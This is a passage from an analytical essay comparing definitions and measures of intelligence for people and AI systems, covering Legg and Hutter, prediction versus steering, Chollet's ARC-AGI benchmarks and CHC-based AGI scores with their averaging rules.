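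Legg and Hutter's formula already does something like this by placing every agent in the same environments and treating any available resources as part of the environment. An agent that starts as the ruler of a country gets no advantage, because every other agent gets the same start. Patel's objection therefore works against the informal definition and raw optimization power, but much less well against universal intelligence.

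For real people, holding resources fixed requires choosing a starting date. If the comparison starts at Stalin's birth as a cobbler's son, his rise to power counts as steering, but if it starts in 1945, only his use of that power counts. The earlier date seems fairer, but it brings back the problem of the lottery winner, because many revolutionaries wanted to rule Russia and one of them was likely to succeed even if they were all equally able.

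Patel prefers to look at groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, whereas a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The example illustrates well how one person's intelligence can benefit others. The national correlation is weaker evidence, because rich countries can also afford the schooling and nutrition that raise test scores.

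Patel concludes that automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone than a single AI is to outthink everyone. A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum questions whether the two are so different. Unlike a human leader, an AI model can run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals, so it may not need to win anyone's trust to act as a group. Anyone who compares a model with a person therefore has to decide whether to count one copy or all the copies that the available computers can run. Counting all of them can make the model look far more capable even though the model itself hasn't changed.

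### Prediction and steering

A weather model may forecast rain better than any person, but it doesn't try to bring about rain or sunshine. It has no preference ordering over the weather, so its optimization power is undefined. Its coverage is still measurable as the number of questions in a set that it answers correctly.

Yudkowsky and Soares include such systems by dividing the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* uses the stock market as an example of good prediction. The market forecasts companies' short-term share prices better than almost any individual can, because people get rich by correcting its mistakes. The example of good steering is Stockfish, a chess program that checkmates human opponents whatever they try.

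Forecasting can be judged more objectively than steering. All forecasts of tomorrow's weather can be checked against the same weather, and logarithmic scoring is a standard way to grade them. As two forecasters with the same information improve, their forecasts tend to become more alike. But two generals on opposite sides of a war can both become extremely skilled without their goals getting any closer, so anyone measuring their skill has to know what each was trying to do. If Alice loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob.

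Yudkowsky and Soares support the division between prediction and steering with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They write that, roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function. One can check the probabilities against the world, but no observation makes one utility function more correct than another. Aesop's fox mixes up the two when he fails to reach some grapes and decides they were probably sour. If that belief later leads him to turn down the same grapes when he could easily have them, his failure at steering has damaged his predictions and lost him a good meal.

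Some skill at steering can be judged objectively, even though the choice of goal is free. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an instructor can teach someone to drive without knowing where they will want to go. Evaluators can also give two agents the same goal, as the rules of chess do, and compare how well they pursue it. Benchmarks usually do this, which is why skill is so much easier to compare on a benchmark than in politics.

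Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a very powerful predictor could avoid steering. To predict the physical world well, a mind may have to design experiments, notice that it needs stronger magnets and change its plans. Even deciding what to think about next is a form of steering. Their argument is convincing for a system that has to gather its own evidence and choose its own methods. It applies less to a weather model, whose engineers supply the data and decide what it calculates. The model's forecasts can still have a large effect on the world when people act on them, but those people are pursuing their own goals, not the model's.

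The best measure therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. For finding out how much an AI system could change the world, the best measure is steering, including all the money, computers and human help the system can get, because those resources affect the outcome whether or not they count as intelligence. An employer choosing between a person and a model needs to know what share of the work each can do within the tries and time the job allows, which is a form of coverage. Comparing how well two minds are designed requires giving them equal resources and the same goal, and testing them in many domains. If the aim is only to learn how well a system understands some part of the world, it is enough to measure the accuracy of its predictions, which doesn't require knowing its goals.

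## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A contest between a person and a machine shows which is better at a task today, but not how much each had to know or practice to get there. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this makes most such contests uninformative. Developers can make a machine as skilled as they like at a particular task by building in their own knowledge of it or by adding training data.

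Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores every past situation with a response, and handles a new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike the ones in the table. Chollet saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

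Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using a general ability that also helps people learn many other things, but a chess program may have learned nothing. If a programmer studies a puzzle from an IQ test and writes a program that solves it, Chollet credits the intelligence to the programmer.

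### Dividing skill by knowledge and practice

Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here *T* is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value someone places on reaching that level. *C* is a course of training that gets the system there, and *p* is the probability of that course, so a learner that succeeds only half the time gets half the credit. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which is Kolmogorov complexity again:

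- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contains before any training.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant information that each step of training offers and the system doesn't yet have, added up over all the steps.
- *GD*, for generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that fits the training examples.

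Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The very short rule "anything above 0 is true" fits both. If the test then includes −0.1 and the right label is "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that copies the label of the nearest stored number gets it right.

Now suppose two systems learn a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Both know 200 of those bits at the start, so *P* is 0.2, and *GD* is 0.5 for both. Eight lessons contain the other 800 bits, 100 in each. System A absorbs each lesson the first time, so its experience is 800 bits and *E* is 0.8. System B picks up only 25 bits at a time and has to go through each lesson four times. On those four passes the lesson offers 100, 75, 50 and 25 bits that B doesn't have yet, or 250 in total, so eight lessons come to 2,000 bits and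 *E* is 2. If skill and value are both 1, then

$$I_A = \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.5, \qquad I_B = \frac{0.5}{0.2 + 2} \approx 0.23$$

The two end up equally good at the task, but A is more than twice as intelligent by this measure. Training A on the repeats wouldn't change its score, because they contain nothing new to it. A system with the whole solution built in would be just as good at the task but score zero, since it has nothing left to generalize.

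As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate the exact score for a real system, so Chollet gives rules for a fair comparison. The person and the machine should start with similar knowledge, and both should be able to learn the tasks and reach the same level of skill. Whichever needs less experience to do so is more intelligent. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and thinks that, for now, researchers can meaningfully assess intelligence only on human tasks.

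### Puzzles meant to defeat practice

Chollet's paper came with a test built on these rules, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to slide one shape until it touches another. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to construct the second grid of the pair, with three tries and no credit for a partly correct grid. Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

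The tasks require no knowledge beyond what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a small set of expectations that people seem to have from birth. They cover objects (which hold together and don't vanish), agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Chollet wrote that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation tasks without practice. People need about 30 seconds per task on average, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

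Machines scored poorly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches stayed below that level until 2024. In the 2024 competition, systems that continue training on the examples in each new task reached 53.5%. Models that reason at length before answering then took the lead, and by June 2026 ARC Prize listed a top score of 98.5%. Cheap systems have improved too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network that scores 44% on the public tasks after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, at a cost of 67 cents for the whole run.

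ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid and assumes the same knowledge, but its tasks combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or use symbols whose meaning must be inferred from the examples. The foundation tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each one was solvable. They took about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as people took on the first version.

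ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Competition systems have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an open-source model scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four graphics cards and twelve hours. For a run of 240 tasks, that is at most 12 minutes on one card per task. Commercial models do slightly better, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a much cheaper program, with no neural network, that scores 13.33% on the public tasks for $0.000035 each.

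The foundation suspects that developers achieved some of this progress by training on large numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned they could. A model can generate new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. In one test, the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think included the statement that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. Those are the correct ARC color codes, but the prompt didn't mention the codes or ARC. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC tasks, though it doesn't show how much they helped.

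### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Players aren't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game, or environment, has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The games rely on Core Knowledge, including intuitive physics such as gravity, and avoid letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". Only 25 environments are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help only a little.

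The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, or environment, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they encountered it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that at least two people solved each one. Many environments had six or more successful players, but an individual could still fail many of the environments they tried. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

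The score for a level depends on the number of actions. If *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the machine took,

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating people. To set *h*, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and takes the one in the middle (the third of five, for example). If that person needed 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The square is severe on people too. Someone who finishes every level with 25% more actions than the baseline scores 64%.

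At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The best official score reached 7.8% in early July and 30.2% later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. The run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 environments. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine environments, plus $5 for each one they solved. That comes to roughly $20 per solved environment, about one-seventeenth of Astra's cost.

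Counting actions leaves out the cost of computing. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, only moves in the game count against the score, so a model can compute for as long as it likes between them. The foundation chose actions as a single stand-in for data, time, computing power and risk. They're a sensible stand-in for data and risk, since each move reveals something about the game and might lose it, but a poor one for computing power. Sometimes, though, taking fewer actions does lower the cost. On one setup, Astra's total bill fell from $48,090 to $26,098 when it thought harder before each move, because it needed far fewer moves.

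ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also plots scores against cost per task and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. This cost reflects computing power, but only the power used during the test. Chollet's formula, by contrast, counts everything relevant that a system learned beforehand and ignores computing power, which he mentions only as a possible extension.

### How much the interface matters

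Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on what information a model retains between moves. The standard harness carries over only the model's notes, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table gives percentages from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
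| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed histories, tripled an earlier model's score in July 2026.

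Software written for particular games can have an even larger effect. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. NVIDIA (2026) used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% on the public games, but the foundation doesn't accept public scores as evidence of progress. It released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

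At launch, the foundation wanted official scores to come from models without any harness, arguing that a future AGI won't need special help with new tasks. Excluding a harness makes sense if it contains strategies for these games, because part of the skill then belongs to whoever wrote it. But memory is different, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap that no human tester had. The adapter scores therefore seem fairer for comparisons with people.

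### What counts as experience

Natural selection has been shaping animal brains for roughly half a billion years, so the five minutes a person spends on a grid puzzle might be only a small part of the training behind the solution. Chollet's formula counts whatever evolution supplied as priors, but it adds priors and experience together, so counting it as experience instead wouldn't change the total. The total depends on how much information about the task evolution passed on, not on how many years that took. Chollet thinks this amount is small, because genes accumulate information very slowly and only about things that stay stable for a long time. People also share most of Core Knowledge with other primates, which can't do the puzzles.

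That answer works for knowledge about objects and space, but not as well for inborn ways of learning. Chollet says a test shouldn't control for those, because they are the intelligence it is meant to measure. But his formula doesn't exempt them, since *P* covers everything in the initial system, and he admits that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is subjective. The brain's navigation machinery, for example, could count as either. And if people get credit for learning methods that came from evolution, a language model should get credit for any it acquired from training on text.

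Chollet's ratio counts only relevant information, so in principle it still applies to a model that has read most of what people have ever written. Reading every cookbook, for example, gives a model almost no advantage on a grid puzzle. But nobody knows how much of such a model's training was relevant, so the ratio's denominator is unknown. Vakde's network is much easier to judge because it trained only on about a thousand ARC puzzles. Its 44% could reflect either more or less efficient learning than a commercial model's 98.5%. High ARC scores measure skill rather than Chollet's ratio, though they are still evidence that a model can solve puzzles it hasn't seen.

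Even with a known denominator, the formula can score a slower learner above a faster one. Suppose a surgeon and a novice learn the same new operation, and both absorb everything the first time. The surgeon already knows 90% of what it takes and learns the rest in a week, so *P* is 0.9 and *E* is 0.1. The novice starts with nothing and takes ten years, so *P* is 0 and *E* is 1. Both denominators are 1. The surgeon's generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.1, because only a tenth of the solution is new to them, while the novice's could easily be 0.5. The novice would then score at least five times as high, even though the surgeon would probably learn the next operation faster. Chollet's rules would forbid this comparison because the two start with such different knowledge. But most people want to compare a person with a language model, and those also start with very different knowledge.

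### Slow learners with vast skill

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. The obvious test case is a system that learns slowly but ends up knowing a great deal. If a model needs a thousand times as much training as a doctor but then makes better diagnoses, its patients have no reason to care how much training it needed. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people want a system to do only one task.

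Slow learning also matters less for software than for people. Every medical student has to learn anatomy from scratch, but a developer can train a model once and copy it. Even if the model needs a thousand times as much training as a person, that disadvantage can disappear when the training is spread across millions of users.

Slow learning is a disadvantage when practice is scarce or dangerous, or when the task keeps changing. A new disease, for example, may give doctors only a few dozen cases to learn from. Vast knowledge can help even then, because few problems are new in every respect. So a slow learner is less intelligent in a way that matters, but mainly on problems where its existing knowledge is of little use.

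### Adaptation instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that humans are specialists, want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to beat people at anything important that people do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They favor definitions based on learning because these have an obvious metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. A definition based on performance, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, would require testing a system on an ever-growing list of jobs.

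Some critics dismiss Chollet's definition as inconsistent because he speaks of "human-like general intelligence" while conceding that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This objection is mostly about the word "general". Chollet had already argued that human intelligence is specialized, using examples such as route planning. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. His formula works for any set of tasks, whether or not people can do them.

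Measuring speed of adaptation avoids the odd result with the surgeon, because the surgeon is faster. But developers can again inflate their score, this time by training a system on similar tasks in advance. The ranking also depends on the unit. Astra adapted to the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than people if we count actions, but people would rank first if we counted dollars. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each task, and that problem is as open here as it was for AGI.

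The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett also starts from adaptation, with an emphasis on limited resources, but he keeps the term AGI and defines it as an artificial scientist. Science is a demanding test of adaptation because nobody can train on answers that don't exist yet, and experiments usually cost too much to run them all. A scientist also has to choose which questions to ask. Alpöge steered the search in the Riemann proof, so Claude's part falls short of doing science alone. The definition is a high bar for people too, most of whom have never made a scientific discovery.

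The ARC Prize Foundation is moving in a similar direction. ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027, will target what the foundation calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Scoring such tasks will be harder than counting moves in a game, because the test's writers may not have thought of the best answer.

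## Intelligence as a profile of human mental abilities

Chollet defines intelligence as a single ability, the efficient learning of new skills. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, object that learning is only a small part of what psychologists measure in people. Psychologists normally give a person a battery of separate tests, covering things like vocabulary, reasoning, memory and speed, and report how the person did on each kind of test as well as overall. Some AI researchers want to assess machines in the same way. They list the main human mental abilities, test a system on each one, and compare its profile of scores with a person's.

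### What psychologists measure in people

Spearman's finding has held up well. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The g factor typically accounts for 35% to 50% of the variation in people's scores on a battery of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance, so two people with the same total score can be good at different things.

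The best-known classification of those narrower abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three levels. The bottom level contains narrow abilities such as induction, reading comprehension and memory span. Narrow abilities that correlate closely with each other form a broad ability at the middle level. A 2018 review listed 17 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, visual processing, processing speed and learning efficiency. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, typically at around 0.60 to 0.65, and the theory places g at the top level to account for this.

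Psychologists disagree about whether g is real. Horn preferred to leave it out and record only that the broad abilities are related. Supporters of network models think narrow abilities influence one another, which could produce the correlations without a common cause.

Even for those who accept it, g is a pattern across people. The psychologist Arthur Jensen stressed that nobody can find it by studying one person, because it consists of differences between people that line up from test to test. If everyone got identical scores, there would be no g factor, although everyone could still reason. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs and orangutans, so having one doesn't imply a human level of ability. A battery can therefore give a single AI model a profile and an average, but it can't show that the model has g. (Whether AI models have a general factor of their own, which is the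 subject of *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), is a question about many models at once.)

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned CHC into a test for machines. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, helped develop CHC. The paper counts a system as AGI if it at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The AGI score covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100% counts as AGI.

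| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a sealed can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
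| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

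Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 points for induction and the only point for adaptation, which involves working out a hidden card-sorting rule using only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

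Hendrycks and colleagues define the score by describing tasks and giving examples rather than by fixing a set of questions, and they let graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, and the test can't become obsolete as easily as a benchmark. But two graders may reasonably give the same model different scores.

GPT-5's weaknesses were mostly in perception and memory. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test on which people average 88.9%. On a test of obscure facts, it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions. It scored zero for long-term memory storage because its training was finished and it kept nothing from earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call ways of hiding such gaps "capability contortions". One example is putting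 all of a project's documents into the model's working memory every time. They think this fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

A score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the list, from calculus to keeping a musical beat, and many university graduates would fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues give no score for an actual person, so there is no human baseline to compare with the model's total. The 57% therefore doesn't mean that the model has 57% of an ordinary person's intelligence.

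The score also doesn't measure ability beyond the human standard. GPT-5 already scored the maximum of 10 points for mathematics, so helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis couldn't have earned Claude a higher score. This is reasonable if the aim is to find what a system still lacks, but it makes the total a poor measure of what the system can do at its best.

Scores for later models are hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses their 2025 scores. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4, with software that lets it work as an agent, would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% in every domain. Khoja forecast a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end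 of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

The 57% figure surely no longer describes the best systems. GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is much like the adaptation task that GPT-5 failed. Memory storage may have changed less. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, reports that Astra kept nothing it had learned in the games once the run ended.

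### Google DeepMind's percentiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for establishing human skill levels, which DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework lacked. It uses a different list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

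The two lists overlap a good deal, but their differences affect the results. DeepMind's list has separate faculties for attention, metacognition and social cognition, but not for mathematics or literacy, which together make up a fifth of the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 720 out of 1,000 people on memory is at the 72nd percentile.

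Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Few people meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in 11 would be. A system could therefore fail this standard and still have a better profile than most people.

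Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose nearly everyone reads between 97% and 100% of ordinary clocks correctly. A model that reads 96% correctly would be at the bottom of the human distribution, even though it would rarely misread the time. On a task where people's scores are widely spread, a much larger gap might lower its rank by only a few percentiles.

Whether to count a system's tools as part of its intelligence is a harder problem. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that this is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. When a model looks up a historical date, the result shows that it can search but reveals little about its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues count searching as another contortion that hides poor recall. I would side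 with Burnell and colleagues for predicting how useful a system will be, and with Hendrycks and colleagues for diagnosing what is wrong with the model inside it.

Burnell and colleagues present profiles of hypothetical systems, so their profiles don't yet place any real model on the human distribution. They note that good private tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

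The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a third scheme in 2025. It has nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and social interaction, each with five levels, the highest of which is full human ability. Two of the scales cover physical skills, which the AGI score leaves out. Experts assign the levels from published evidence. The level descriptions are easier for government officials to understand than percentiles, but the steps between levels may not be equal, so an average of the levels wouldn't mean much.

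### How the averaging rule decides the answer

Suppose a system scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 70. Its geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is about 52. Its harmonic mean, four divided by the sum of 1/90, 1/90, 1/90 and 1/10, is 30. A second system that scores 60 on every ability gets 60 under all three rules, so it ranks below the first system under the arithmetic mean and above it under the other two.

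The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. This fits poorly with Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and that it would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile and describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among several.

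Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages that includes all three of the rules above:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* is the score in each of *n* domains. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* punish weak domains more severely. Fourati calculates the result for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them, which puts GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. (The ordinary average in this calculation is 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published score.)

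The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati treats a zero. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the replacement were 1% of the full score, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the final result about 36%. No practical memory test could distinguish an ability level of one millionth of the full score from one of 1%.

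Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. That match now looks like a coincidence. GPT-6 Astra reached 95% on the same puzzles, but if it would still get a zero for memory storage, its score on Fourati's measure couldn't be more than about 38%, even with full marks in the other nine domains.

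The same ceiling would apply to a blind person, who would score zero for visual processing and lose points for visual working memory. With perfect scores on everything else, that person would have an ordinary average of up to 86% but would score less than 38% on Fourati's measure. Nobody would conclude that a blind mathematician lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but Fourati's measure can't allow for that because a zero in any ability sharply lowers the overall score.

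The same question applies to averages inside each domain. GPT-5's 6 points out of 10 for auditory processing came entirely from recognizing speech and from the quality of its voice. It scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing speech sounds. When Fourati also uses a geometric mean inside the domain, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to almost nothing.

The right rule for combining scores depends on the task. Someone who wants a letter translated loses nothing if the translator forgets it the next day, so a low score for memory storage shouldn't count for much. In managing a project over several months, the same weakness could make every other ability useless. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of legal research, in which skill at mathematics can't make up for citing a case that doesn't exist. No single rule suits all these tasks,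 which is a good reason to keep the profile rather than reduce it to one score.

### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

All these totals depend on the assumption that a score means roughly the same for a machine as for a person. Gignac and Szodorai doubt this because of how machines are trained. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a new goal, through perception and thought in people and through algorithms in machines. Achievement is what someone has learned to do in a particular field through instruction or practice, and expertise is mastery after extensive practice.

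A typical adult can repeat back about seven digits after hearing them once. After some 250 hours of practice, two college students could repeat 68 and 82, and one of them later reached 106. Those would be astonishing results on an intelligence test, but the students had become experts at digits, and their scores no longer indicated how good their memories were in general. Other research has found that people who train on digits don't even get better at remembering letters.

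Language models may have had the equivalent of this practice for almost any published test. In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but that the evidence for intelligence was weak. About half of GPT-5's AGI score reflects achievement or expertise, since 29 of its 57 points came from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The ARC-AGI-3 results are better evidence of intelligence as Gignac and Szodorai define it, because the games were new to the models and the scoring was objective.

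Another reason for doubt is that models can fail in ways that people don't. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who shifts the letters one by one should do about equally well on both. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better in a follow-up the next year, although it still did better on common phrases than on rare ones.

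Newer models still have some of these peculiarities. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. When they described the same patterns in words, the models' scores rose by 15 to 40 points and exceeded most people's. The picture version had apparently tested the models' visual perception more than their reasoning. Most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 also came from visual perception.

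Averages can hide other kinds of instability. Reynolds describes a 2026 experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the model's average score moved by less than one percentage point, while its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points, with gains and losses mostly canceling out. People get distracted too, but the experiment had no human comparison group, so it isn't clear how unusual this is.

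Psychologists have a formal way to check whether a test works equally well for two groups, called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain it with a standard model of how a person's answer depends on an underlying trait:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \, \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on question *i*, and $\xi$ is the latent ability, which nobody can observe directly. $\alpha_i$ reflects how easy the question is, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. A test is invariant if two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to.

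Repeating seven digits would probably fail this check. In people, the result varies with working memory, which is related to reasoning. A language model that receives the digits as text can copy them, so nearly every model gets full marks. For models, $\lambda_i$ on the same test is therefore close to zero, and the result doesn't measure how well any of them reasons.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new ones. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which might display a number even though the robot has no pulse. (Olawale Salaudeen, one of the five authors, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.) Their argument is strongest against treating a high score as proof of a human trait. It is weaker as a case for abandoning the tests, because a model that finds the right answer to a new logic problem has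 solved it, regardless of its internal process.

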